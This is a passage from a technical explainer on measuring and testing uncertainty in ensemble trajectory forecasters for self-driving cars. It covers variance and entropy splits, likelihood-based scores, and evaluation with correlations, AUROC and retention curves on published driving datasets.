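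The average of the members' variances estimates motion uncertainty, and the variance of their means estimates model uncertainty. In the example, the five forward positions have a variance of 2. If the members' variances are 1, 1, 2.25, 1 and 2.25, their average is 1.5. The total variance is then 3.5, of which model uncertainty accounts for 57 percent, and the standard deviation is 1.87 metres.

The same split works in two dimensions with covariance matrices in place of variances. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* draws many samples from each member's forecast distribution over the car's acceleration and turning rate, and converts each sample into a path. The motion part is the covariance of the paths within a member, averaged over the members, and the model part is the covariance of the members' mean paths.

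The equation holds for distributions of any shape, but how well it separates motion uncertainty from model uncertainty depends on how accurate the members' variances are. In an unfamiliar scene, each member extrapolates both the noise and the position, and five members can all predict the same variance that is much too small. The motion part is then too low, and the model part does not make up for it.

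### Where the variance misleads

The variance describes the forecasts well when they form a single cloud. If a car can turn left or right, the forecasts form two clouds, with the mean between them.

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a large collection of driving recordings for testing forecasts under distribution shift, gives an example in which two scores rank the same forecasts differently. An imaginary road user ends up near −10 or near +10 with equal probability. A model that forecasts both positions, each with a weight of one half, has an expected weighted error of 201.5 (the figures correspond to squared distances), while a model that forecasts 0 twice has an error of 101.5. A score based on the probability density at the true position, for which lower is also better, ranks the correct pair first, with 1.09 against 50.75 for the two zeros.

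The variance of the members' means can also fail to reflect complete disagreement between them. Suppose one member forecasts that a car at a crossroads will turn left or right, each with probability one half, and another forecasts with certainty that it will go straight on. If the left turn ends ten metres to the left and the right turn ten metres to the right, both members have a mean sideways position of zero. The sideways variance of the means is then zero, so the split gives a sideways model uncertainty of zero, although the two forecasts have no outcome in common.

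Another difficulty is that the covariance depends on the shape of the road. *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares a fork with a T-junction. In both, the forecaster has to predict whether the driver will go left or right, but the covariance is much larger at the T-junction because its branches lie farther apart. If the branches end two metres to either side at the fork and ten metres at the T-junction, the sideways variances for an even choice are 4 and 100 square metres. Li and colleagues regard this difference as an artefact of the road layout and prefer a score that is the same for both.

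Whether the effect of distance on the score is an artefact depends on what the score is for. A wrong guess gives an error of twenty metres at the T-junction but only four at the fork. An engineer has some reason to keep the distance in the score when predicting the ADE in metres, but not when checking whether a situation is new to the model.

### Splitting the entropy

Entropy avoids both problems because it depends on probabilities and not on the distances between outcomes. For a choice among separate manoeuvres, with probability $P(z)$ for manoeuvre $z$, it is

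$$H(P) = -\sum_z P(z)\ln P(z) .$$

It is zero when one manoeuvre is certain, and $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats when two are equally likely. Write $P_m$ for the probabilities of member $m$ and $\bar P$ for the average over members. The entropy splits much like the variance:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar P)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(P_m)}_{\text{motion}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{model}} .$$

The difference $I$ is the mutual information between the manoeuvre and the choice of member. It measures how much one would learn about what the car will do by knowing which member to rely on. If all members give the same probabilities, $I$ is zero.

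In one example at a T-junction, one member gives left 0.9 and right 0.1, and the other gives left 0.1 and right 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each side, so the total entropy is 0.693. Each member's own entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. The model uncertainty is the total entropy minus the average of the members' entropies, 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both members give 0.5 and 0.5 instead, the total is again 0.693, but each member's own entropy is also 0.693, so the model uncertainty is zero. The table compares these two cases with the fork and the crossroads. In the table, every manoeuvre is a single end point and only the sideways variance is used.

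| Two members' forecasts | Motion variance (m²) | Model variance (m²) | Total entropy | Motion entropy | Model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction, 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 | 36 | 64 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| T-junction, both 0.5/0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Fork, 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 | 1.44 | 2.56 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Crossroads, one left or right, one straight on | 50 | 0 | 1.040 | 0.347 | 0.693 |

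The crossroads has the highest model entropy that two members can produce. With $M$ members the maximum is $\ln M$, which is 1.10 for three members and 1.61 for five, so scores from ensembles of different sizes are not directly comparable.

Shao and colleagues calculate these three entropies for five members that each choose among going straight, turning left, turning right and stopping. On test recordings from the intersection where they had trained the members, the total averaged 0.318, with 0.250 from motion and 0.068 from the model. They also use the negative of the highest averaged probability as a score. It is easy to compute but cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since it is −0.5 for both T-junctions in the table.

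### Entropy for positions

Most forecasters predict paths, which can end at any position, so the sum over manoeuvres becomes an integral over positions. This integral usually has no exact formula, so Distelzweig and colleagues estimate it by random sampling.

1. Take the end positions of all the paths that one member forecasts.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to them, which is a weighted sum of several bell curves. This gives a probability density $f_m(y)$ for every position $y$. If the forecaster already puts out such a mixture, use it directly.
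3. Repeat this for every member, and draw the same number $N'$ of random positions from each mixture.
4. Average the members' densities to get $\bar f(y)$, and estimate the total entropy from all $N = MN'$ positions.
5. Estimate each member's own entropy from the positions drawn from its own mixture, and average over the members to get the motion part.
6. Subtract the motion part from the total to get the model part.

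With $y_n$ for the positions from all members together and $y_n^m$ for those from member $m$, the estimates are

$$\hat H_{\text{total}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln \bar f(y_n), \qquad \hat H_{\text{motion}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{n=1}^{N'}\ln f_m(y_n^m).$$

Suppose one of two members predicts that the car takes the left branch and the other predicts the right. A position drawn from the left member's mixture has some density $d$ under that mixture and practically none under the other, so the averaged density is $d/2$. Its negative logarithm, $-\ln(d/2)$, is $\ln 2$ higher than $-\ln d$. The same difference holds for every sample from either member, so the model uncertainty is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. If the two mixtures are identical, the averaged density is $d$ and the difference is zero.

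Partial overlap gives values in between. If both members forecast a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, the model uncertainty is about 0.11 nats when their centres are one metre apart and about 0.34 when they are two metres apart. Only the ratio of this distance to the standard deviation matters, so two members 20 centimetres apart with standard deviations of 10 centimetres also give 0.34. Li and colleagues consider this independence of scale an advantage for spotting unfamiliar scenes. It can be a nuisance for a planner, because a 20-centimetre difference rarely matters in traffic.

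The method's weak point is the fit, because a handful of end positions gives little information about how wide each bell curve should be, and the widths strongly affect the result. If the fitted curves are very narrow, the curves of two members whose end positions are half a metre apart barely overlap, and the model uncertainty comes out close to its maximum even though both forecast the same turn. If the curves are too wide, they overlap even when the forecasts differ substantially, and the model uncertainty comes out too low. An engineer should therefore set a minimum width, such as the usual position error in easy scenes, and use the same minimum for all members.

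Li and colleagues avoid the fit by having the forecaster put out probabilities for a grid. Their system, UQnet, covers an area 46 metres wide that extends from 12 metres behind the car to 75 metres ahead. For each square, a member gives the probability that the car will be there in three seconds. Seven members produce seven grids. Written as sums over squares of area $a$, with $P_{m,c}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to square $c$ and $\bar P_c$ for the average over members, the two uncertainties are

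$$H_{\text{motion}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_c P_{m,c}\ln\frac{P_{m,c}}{a}, \qquad I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_c P_{m,c}\ln\frac{P_{m,c}}{\bar P_c} .$$

The second formula averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each member's grid from the mean grid. This divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, and its average equals the mutual information found by subtracting entropies. For the T-junction with member forecasts of 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9, each member's divergence from 0.5/0.5 is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368, the same value as before. The area of the squares matters only for the motion part. Switching from one-metre to half-metre squares without adjusting $a$ would shift every motion entropy by 1.39 nats.

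UQnet's motion entropy needs one further correction. To make training easier, Li and colleagues blurred each true position with a bell curve 0.7 metres wide, so even a perfect forecaster would have an entropy of 2.12 nats. Entropies do not simply subtract, so they convert the entropy into the smallest mean squared error it allows and subtract the variance of the blur there:

$$\text{MSE}_{\min} = \frac{e^{H}}{2\pi e} - 0.49 .$$

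Most cases in their data had an entropy of around 2.5, which gives 0.22 square metres, or an error of about half a metre. They warn that with a small ensemble the absolute size of the model part of the uncertainty can be far from correct, but they consider such an ensemble good enough for ranking cases by how unusual they are.

Other grid methods use simpler scores. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that measures confidence by the variance of the predicted probability map. This score requires no ensemble but does not separate motion uncertainty from model uncertainty.

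### Comparing the likelihood of one path

All these scores compare the members' whole distributions. Another approach computes the likelihood of a single path under each member. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) uses this approach in Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), a method for choosing the self-driving car's own path.

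Each member of RIP learns from recordings of expert driving and can calculate a probability density $q_m(y \mid x)$ for any path $y$ in a scene $x$. It does so by multiplying the densities of the successive positions, each of which depends on the positions before it. RIP first chooses the plan that scores best across the ensemble. The spread is the variance of the members' log-likelihoods for that plan:

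$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_m\left[\ln q_m(y \mid x)\right].$$

If three members give a plan log-likelihoods of −2, −2.5 and −3, the variance is 0.17. If they give −2, −9 and −16, it is 32.7, which means that one member assigns the plan a likelihood typical of expert driving and another assigns it a much lower one. When the variance exceeds a threshold, an extended version of RIP queries a human expert about what to do.

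The score is sensitive to how narrow the members' distributions are. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre, the log-likelihood is 2 lower one metre from the centre than at the centre, and 18 lower three metres away. A single narrow member can therefore account for most of the variance. Members with the same mean path can also get a high score. If one has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the other of 50, their log-likelihoods for the mean position differ by 3.2 at every time step, and the differences add up along the path. Distelzweig and colleagues call the score a heuristic, and in their tests it followed the forecasting error less closely than their entropies did.

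Malinin and colleagues adapted RIP to forecasting other vehicles, where no single plan exists to be scored. They proceed as follows.

1. Each member generates ten paths for the vehicle, so five members give fifty.
2. Every member calculates the log-likelihood of every path, including those from the other members.
3. For each path, combine the members' log-likelihoods into one score, either their mean or their mean minus their standard deviation.
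4. Keep the five paths with the highest scores.
5. Combine these five scores in the same way, and reverse the sign to get the uncertainty for this vehicle.

With the mean, this is closer to a measure of total uncertainty than to a spread, because paths have low likelihoods wherever the members' distributions are wide, even if all the members are identical. Subtracting the standard deviation in step 3 accounts for differences between members. For the two sets of log-likelihoods above, it lowers the scores from −2.5 to −2.9 and from −9 to −14.7. But in step 5, the standard deviation measures differences between paths, so it adds no information about the members.

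### Choosing the paths and the moment

The formulas can be applied to different paths and time steps, and these choices can change the result as much as the choice of formula does. Shao and colleagues varied only the paths used to compute predictive entropy. They tested this on the forecaster Trajectron++, with five members and ten paths per member, and on their own forecaster, with four manoeuvres.

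| Paths in the calculation | What the entropy mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| Five members' paths for the same manoeuvre | Model uncertainty |
| The most probable path of each member | Model uncertainty |
| One average path for each manoeuvre | Motion uncertainty |
| The ten paths of one member, with the result averaged over members | Motion uncertainty |
| All fifty paths | Total uncertainty |

Comparing the same manoeuvre across members isolates model uncertainty most cleanly, but the manoeuvre has to be chosen first. In their tests, Shao and colleagues used the one that the road user actually made, which a car on the road cannot know in advance. The car could instead use the manoeuvre with the highest averaged probability, or calculate the entropy for every manoeuvre and weight the results by probability.

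Computing the spread from each member's most probable path is simpler, but it can exaggerate small differences between members. Suppose one member gives a left turn at a T-junction a probability of 0.51 and a right turn 0.49, and another gives the reverse. Their most probable paths end twenty metres apart, and the spread is ten metres. The mutual information is only 0.0002 nats, because the two forecasts are practically the same.

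One way around this is to cluster the paths of all members before calculating anything. A clustering routine sorts the paths, still labelled by member, into groups such as left turns and right turns. An engineer can then compute the mutual information between members and groups, which shows whether the members differ about the manoeuvre, and the covariance of their positions within each group, which shows whether they differ about how the car will carry it out. If only one member forecasts a U-turn, that path forms its own group and the mutual information rises. The result depends on the number of groups, since a routine limited to two might put the U-turn in with the left turns.

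Shao and colleagues tried joint clustering on PGP, a forecaster that samples many routes along the lanes and groups them into a few final paths. The spread of PGP's final paths had been a weak predictor of its errors, and clustering the outputs of all five members together made it a somewhat better one.

The predictive entropy formula does not include the paths' probabilities, so a path with a probability of 0.02 widens the ellipse as much as one with 0.6. Weighting each path by its probability when calculating the mean and covariance corrects this, but makes the spread depend on the members' probabilities, which are least reliable in rare situations.

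Distelzweig et al. and Li et al. compute the spread only at the last time step of the forecast, when the members are usually farthest apart. This misses earlier differences. Two members may forecast the same end position for a car but lane changes one second apart, which matters a great deal to a vehicle beside it. A planner that checks for collisions at every step needs a covariance at every step, while a warning system may need only one number per road user.

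Spread in metres also grows with speed. If the members' speed forecasts differ by 5 percent, their positions after three seconds are 1.5 metres apart for a car at 10 metres per second and 4.5 metres apart for a car at 30. Ranking cases by spread therefore partly ranks them by speed. This can help predict errors in metres, because they also grow with speed, but an engineer looking for unfamiliar situations should compare cars of similar speed.

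### From many road users to one score

Some decisions, such as handing control back to a human driver, need a single score for all the road users in a scene. The mean is a poor choice because it hides a large spread for one road user. If one car has a spread of 5 metres and nine others have 0.2 metres each, the mean is 0.68 metres. With forty-nine others at 0.2 metres, it falls to 0.30 metres.

Taking the maximum over road users keeps a single uncertain car visible, but the maximum rises with the number of road users. Scenes in the Shifts dataset contain 29 on average. If each has an independent one percent chance of exceeding the alarm threshold without good reason, about a quarter of scenes will set off a false alarm. Counting only road users whose forecast sets come near the automated car's intended path reduces the number considered by excluding, for example, a van parked two streets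 away. It can also exclude the road user that matters most if every ensemble member has missed the manoeuvre that would bring it into that path.

Robust Imitative Planning avoids the question by scoring the car's own plan, which gives one number for the whole scene. But this number does not show which road user caused the uncertainty, so the planner cannot respond by giving that road user more room.

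## Testing whether larger spread means larger error

These scores are useful as warnings only if forecasts with higher scores tend to have larger errors. The formulas don't guarantee this, because they compare the ensemble members only with one another and not with what the road user did. A mistake that all members share therefore doesn't raise the score.

### Shared mistakes

Take a single number, such as how far ahead a car will be in three seconds, and write $f$ for the best forecast that the available inputs allow. Member $m$ forecasts $f + b + d_m$. The bias $b$ is the same for all members, and $d_m$ is the member's own deviation, which averages zero and has variance $v$. The car ends up at $f + e$, where the noise $e$ averages zero and has variance $s$. If the deviations and the noise are independent, the squared error of the members' mean forecast $\bar p$ is on average

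$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar p - y)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{v}{M} + s .$$

The squared spread, computed with the divisor $M-1$, is on average $v$. It contains neither the bias nor the noise.

With a bias of 1 metre, $v = 0.25$, $s = 0.5$ and five members, the expected squared error is 1 + 0.05 + 0.5 = 1.55 square metres, while the squared spread is 0.25. Even with a thousand members, the squared error would be about 1.5 and the squared spread still 0.25.

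Made-up values for four kinds of scene show what follows for a warning system. All figures are in square metres, for five members.

| Scene | $b^2$ | $v$ | $s$ | Expected squared error | Squared spread | $v + s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Busy junction | 0 | 0.05 | 4 | 4.01 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| Rare manoeuvre, members differ | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 4 | 4.50 |
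| Rare manoeuvre, shared mistake | 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.51 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The spread is high only for the rare manoeuvre, where the members differ. If the members estimate the noise correctly, adding it to the spread also gives the junction a high score. Both scores rank the scene where the members make the same mistake among the easy ones, even though it has the largest error.

So the spread ranks scenes correctly by error only if $v$ tends to be large in the same scenes as $b^2$ and $s$. This is plausible for rare situations, since scarce data should increase both the differences between members and the error they share. But it has to be tested, and the result can differ between forecasters.

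Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, attribute the bias of modern networks mainly to finite training data and to regularisation, the techniques that keep a network from fitting noise. They demonstrate the effect on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and runs smoothly on the right, where there is a lot. Each network in their ensemble forecast a mean and a variance. On the left, none of the networks had learned the oscillations, yet their means lay close together, so the estimate of model uncertainty was low. Their variances were much too large there, because the error from missing the oscillations was counted as noise.

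The same thing happens in the first numerical example if the members learn a variance. Each member's variance settles near its average squared error on the training data, which is $b^2 + v + s = 1.75$ when averaged over members. The usual split would then attribute 1.75 square metres to motion uncertainty, although the true noise is 0.5, and 0.25 to model uncertainty. The bias does raise the total uncertainty, but it is counted as motion uncertainty. It raises the total only if the mistake occurs in the training data. If no recording contains a U-turn, nothing inflates the variances for U-turns, and a shared mistake there does not raise the estimated uncertainty.

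Jiménez and colleagues also object to $v$ itself. Varying only the random seed shows how much the forecast depends on the seed, but not how much it would change with a different set of recordings. To measure both, they drew 20 separate training sets from the same artificial source and trained ten networks on each. The forecasts varied more across all of these networks than within an ordinary ensemble. Ensembles with bootstrapped training sets also underestimated the variation. The researchers advise treating ensemble estimates as a lower limit on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove.

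Even a perfect uncertainty estimate wouldn't correlate perfectly with the actual error, because each recording contains just one outcome. Suppose the sideways errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre in half of all scenes and 3 metres in the other half, and the spread equals the standard deviation in every scene. The correlation between the spread and the size of the actual errors is still only 0.51, since even a very uncertain forecast sometimes lands close to the true position.

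### Scores for the ranking

The following five scenes serve to illustrate the usual tests. Spreads and errors are in metres.

| Scene | Spread | Error | Rank by spread | Rank by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5 | 5 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. With $u_i$ for the spread and $e_i$ for the error of scene $i$, it is

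$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2 \, \sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}} = \frac{0.68}{\sqrt{0.40 \times 1.78}} = 0.81 .$$

A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Extreme errors strongly affect the correlation. If the error in scene 5 were 20 metres, the scenes would stay in the same order, but the correlation would drop to 0.72.

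The Spearman correlation avoids this by using only the ranks. With $d_i$ for the difference between a scene's two ranks and $n$ for the number of scenes, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.80,$$

and it stays at 0.80 however large the error in scene 5 becomes.

When a forecast is either right or wrong, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a larger spread than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. Trajectory errors are measured in metres, so computing an AUROC requires a threshold that separates failures from successes. If every error above 0.8 metres counts as a failure, scenes 3 and 5 are failures and the other three are successes. The failure has the larger spread in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the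 AUROC is 0.83. For the same scenes, a threshold of 0.6 metres gives 1.0 and a threshold of 0.4 metres gives 0.75. An AUROC for trajectories is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold.

A retention curve tests whether larger spread means larger error without a threshold. The engineer sorts the scenes by spread, removes the one with the largest spread, computes the mean error of the rest, and repeats. For comparison, the engineer can also remove scenes at random or in order of true error, largest first, which is the best possible order.

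| Scenes kept | Mean error, removed by spread | Mean error, best order | Mean error, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| Average | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.900 |

The average over all steps is the area under the curve. The improvement score, which Shao and colleagues use, places it between the random order and the best order:

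$$\text{IS} = \frac{0.900 - 0.605}{0.900 - 0.545} = 0.83 .$$

In other words, sorting by spread achieves 83 percent of the reduction that perfect knowledge of the errors would have achieved.

The area is most sensitive to errors in the scenes with the smallest spread, because those scenes stay in the calculation longest. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, write this out as part of a proof. Sorted from the smallest spread to the largest, the $j$-th of $n$ scenes contributes its error with the weight

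$$w_j = \sum_{k=j}^{n} \frac{1}{k} .$$

For five scenes the weights are 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20, so an error in the scene with the smallest spread counts more than eleven times as much as the same error in the scene with the largest. Swapping the errors of scenes 1 and 5 raises the area to 1.23 and lowers the improvement score to −0.93, because the members then nearly agree on a forecast that is two metres wrong. This emphasis is right for safety, since an unnoticed mistake is worse than a needless warning.

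### Accuracy can pass for good uncertainty

The area alone is a poor way to compare ensembles because it also falls when the forecasts are more accurate. If a second forecaster's errors were half as large in each of the five scenes and its spread were random, its area would be about 0.45, better than the first forecaster's 0.605. Its improvement score would be zero, because its spread carries no information about its errors.

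Malinin and colleagues deliberately combine the two qualities. Their version of the curve replaces each rejected forecast with the true outcome, as if a human who is always right had taken over, and averages over all cases, including the rejected ones. They point out that a model can reduce the area under this curve either by making smaller errors or by rejecting the worst forecasts earlier. In the five scenes, the area becomes 0.404 when forecasts are rejected by spread, 0.384 in the best order and 0.540 in random order, and the improvement score becomes 0.87. Areas from papers that use different versions of the curve are therefore not comparable.

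A comparison on Argoverse 2 shows how much accuracy can matter. In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of extending HiVT, a forecaster that also predicts the noise around each point of a path. One is a separate network that learns to predict HiVT's error directly, and another is their own evidential version of HiVT. The errors below are ADEs weighted by the probability of each path. The last column, which is not in their paper, divides each method's area by its error.

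| Method | Weighted ADE (m) | Retention area | Area divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT alone | 2.91 | 1.13 | 0.39 |
| HiVT with a network that predicts its error | 2.91 | 1.09 | 0.37 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.44 | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble | 3.20 | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| Evidential, positions only | 2.87 | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| Evidential, positions and probabilities | 2.98 | 1.16 | 0.39 |

The evidential network's area is clearly better than the ensemble's, but almost all of the difference comes from accuracy, since all six methods lie between 0.37 and 0.39 after the division. A random order would give 0.5 in the version of the curve by Malinin and colleagues, which Marvi and colleagues cite. All the methods order the cases better than chance, and by about the same margin.

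The ensemble was at a disadvantage. Marvi and colleagues merged its thirty candidate paths by clustering to make the comparison fair, which may explain why its weighted error was higher than HiVT's. Perhaps the most informative result is that the network trained on recorded errors to predict the error ranked the cases no better than the ensemble did. Much of the error probably depends on information that neither method has.

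### Correlations on nuScenes

Distelzweig and colleagues tested their entropies on nuScenes data without distribution shift. They used three published forecasters, PGP, LAformer and LaPred, and every ensemble had three members. Some ensembles combined separately trained networks, and others sampled three dropout versions of one network. For each ensemble, they estimated the total, motion and model uncertainty and computed the Pearson correlation of each with the minADE over five paths. They also computed this correlation for the variance of the log-likelihoods, which Robust Imitative Planning (RIP) uses.

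| Forecaster | minADE (m) | Total | Motion | Model | RIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each design | 1.22 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Three PGP | 1.22 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Three LAformer | 1.20 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Three LaPred | 1.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| PGP with dropout | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| LAformer with dropout | 1.28 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
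| LaPred with dropout | 1.39 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Single PGP | 1.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Single LAformer | 1.51 | 0.26 | 0.26 | – | – |
| Single LaPred | 1.53 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – | – |

All the correlations are positive, but none is high. At the best correlation, 0.39, a linear fit on the total uncertainty explains about 15 percent of the variance in the errors. Part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is unavoidable, as the example with the correlation of 0.51 shows, but how much can't be determined from the table. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, a study of highway traffic, reports a similar correlation, 0.33, for its ensemble.

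The spread between members, shown in the model uncertainty column, correlates less with the error than total uncertainty does in every ensemble except those made of LaPred. In three of the four ensembles of separately trained networks, adding this spread to the members' own estimates of motion uncertainty raises the correlation by only 0.01 or 0.02. The gain is substantial only for LaPred, from 0.19 to 0.27, and LaPred's own estimates of motion uncertainty are poor.

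Still, the ensembles did better than single models of the same design. Most of this gain appears in the motion column. For LAformer, the entropy of a single model correlates with the error at 0.26, while the average entropy of three members correlates at 0.38. Averaging several noisy estimates of the same quantity would have this effect. But the comparison is imperfect, because Distelzweig and colleagues chose the five paths differently for ensembles and single models, and each correlation refers to the forecaster's own errors.

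Dropout, which needs only one training run, came close to separate training. Its correlation between total uncertainty and error was lower by 0.04 for PGP, 0.02 for LAformer and 0.06 for LaPred. For model uncertainty alone, the dropout version of LAformer was slightly ahead, with 0.28 against 0.25.

RIP's score had correlations between 0.04 and 0.17. It was the weakest in every ensemble except the dropout version of LaPred, where motion uncertainty did slightly worse. Distelzweig and colleagues suspect that RIP's score performs worse because it is a heuristic.

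### Failure detection at an intersection

Shao and colleagues ask the more practical question of whether a monitor could use the uncertainty to pick out failed forecasts. They trained five members on SinD, a dataset of 13,248 trajectories of cars, trucks, bicycles, pedestrians and others at one intersection with traffic lights. Each member observes three seconds and forecasts the next three. It first chooses among the four manoeuvres and then forecasts a path for each, so the two stages can be tested separately.

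In the first stage, a failure means choosing the wrong manoeuvre. The AUROC is the probability that a wrong choice has higher uncertainty than a right one. The evidential network in the last column is a single model.

| Score | Five members | Each member alone | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, sign reversed | 0.918 | 0.858 to 0.867 | 0.912 |
| Total entropy | 0.911 | – | 0.912 |
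| Motion entropy | 0.903 | 0.863 to 0.871 | 0.909 |
| Mutual information (model uncertainty) | 0.864 | – | 0.911 |

The highest probability after averaging over the members is both the simplest score and the best. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, does worse, and at 0.864 it is no better than the entropy of a single member. It ignores motion uncertainty, which matters a lot here. If all five members give left and right a probability of one half each, the mutual information is zero, but the chosen manoeuvre will be wrong half the time.

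The evidential network's AUROC scores are nearly identical, between 0.909 and 0.912, which suggests that its separate measures of uncertainty rank the cases in much the same way. The network takes less computation than the ensemble and detects its own failures almost as well, but it makes more of them, which AUROC does not measure. Shao and colleagues also plotted retention curves of the accuracy, where a larger area under the curve is better. The areas were 0.984 to 0.989 for the ensemble, 0.979 to 0.982 for its single members and 0.978 for the evidential network. They suspect that an extra term in the evidential training loss, which discourages unjustified certainty, made the forecasts less accurate.

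The second stage concerns the path. Here the researchers took the five members' paths for the manoeuvre that the road user actually made, and computed the average predictive entropy (APE) from their positions. The retention areas for the minADE were 0.259 metres in random order, 0.119 when sorted by APE and 0.066 in the best order. The improvement score is

$$\frac{0.259 - 0.119}{0.259 - 0.066} = 0.725,$$

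so the spread across members removed about 73 percent of the removable error. Other scores did less well on the same task. An entropy calculated from the distances between the four manoeuvres' average paths, which mostly reflects motion uncertainty, reached 0.636. The probabilities and entropies from the choice of manoeuvre reached about 0.46, whether they measured total, motion or model uncertainty. Shao and colleagues offer the explanation that scores computed from paths contain information about speed and acceleration, which the manoeuvre probabilities lack.

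These numbers are better than a car could achieve on the road, because they depend on knowing the true manoeuvre, which removes the largest source of motion uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how fast road users will carry out the manoeuvre and which curve they will follow, and the differences between ensemble members are well suited to estimating it.

The test result also depends on which error is used. For the same spread, the improvement score was 0.725 for the best of the five paths, 0.790 for their average path and 0.813 for the mean error of all five. The last score is high partly because the mean squared error of several paths includes their variance, so it grows with the spread even if the spread is unrelated to the error of the average path. This effect is absent from the error of the average path and from the error of whichever path the planner will use.

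### Two forecasters on nuScenes

Shao and colleagues repeated the path test on nuScenes with two published forecasters, without using the true manoeuvre. With Trajectron++, each of five members produced ten paths. Sorting by the entropy of the ten paths, averaged over members, gave an improvement score of 0.778 for the minADE. A single Trajectron++ achieved 0.730 with its own ten paths, so the other four members added 0.048. The scores for the mean error of all paths were above 0.9, partly because of the arithmetic just described. When the spread was computed only from each member's most probable path and measured against the errors of those paths, the score was 0.841.

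With PGP, the same method gave 0.271 for the ensemble and 0.242 for a single model. The retention area, in metres, fell 12 percent, from 0.945 in random order to 0.832. For the Trajectron++ ensemble, it fell 58 percent, from 0.384 to 0.160.

Shao and colleagues name two probable causes in how PGP produces paths. It first samples many routes along the lanes and random numbers that determine how quickly the vehicle advances. K-means clustering then condenses these samples into a few final paths.

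The random numbers come from the same normal distribution in every scene, and training doesn't make them reflect the situation. They spread the samples along the lane whether or not the model has good reason to expect different speeds. Some of the variation in the final paths is therefore the same for easy and difficult scenes, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

Clustering discards information about how common each outcome was. Suppose 95 of 100 samples go straight and 5 turn left in one scene, while in another the samples divide evenly. With two clusters, the routine returns one straight path and one left turn in both scenes. A spread calculated from the positions of the final paths, without their probabilities, is the same for both, although the first forecast is much more certain. If all samples go straight, the routine still returns two paths by splitting a group of similar samples.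 Because the number of paths is fixed, the spread depends partly on how the routine distributes them.

Merging the raw samples of all five members before clustering gave an improvement score of 0.264 for the minADE, above the single model's 0.242 but below the ordinary ensemble's 0.271. The mean forecast error fell from 0.945 to 0.908 metres.

In the experiments of Distelzweig and colleagues, however, which also used nuScenes, three copies of PGP had a correlation of 0.35 for total uncertainty, close to LAformer's 0.39. Their method turns each member's forecast into a probability density before calculating the entropy. These correlations are on a different scale from the improvement scores, but they make it likely that the choice of spread score is part of the problem. A spread score that works for one forecaster needs to be tested again on the next, and its formula may need to change.

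### Which kind of uncertainty predicts the error

The results appear to conflict. Distelzweig and colleagues found that total uncertainty usually predicted the error best and that model uncertainty alone did worse. Shao and colleagues found the same for the choice of manoeuvre but the opposite for the path, where the spread between ensemble members predicted the error better than a measure of motion uncertainty did.

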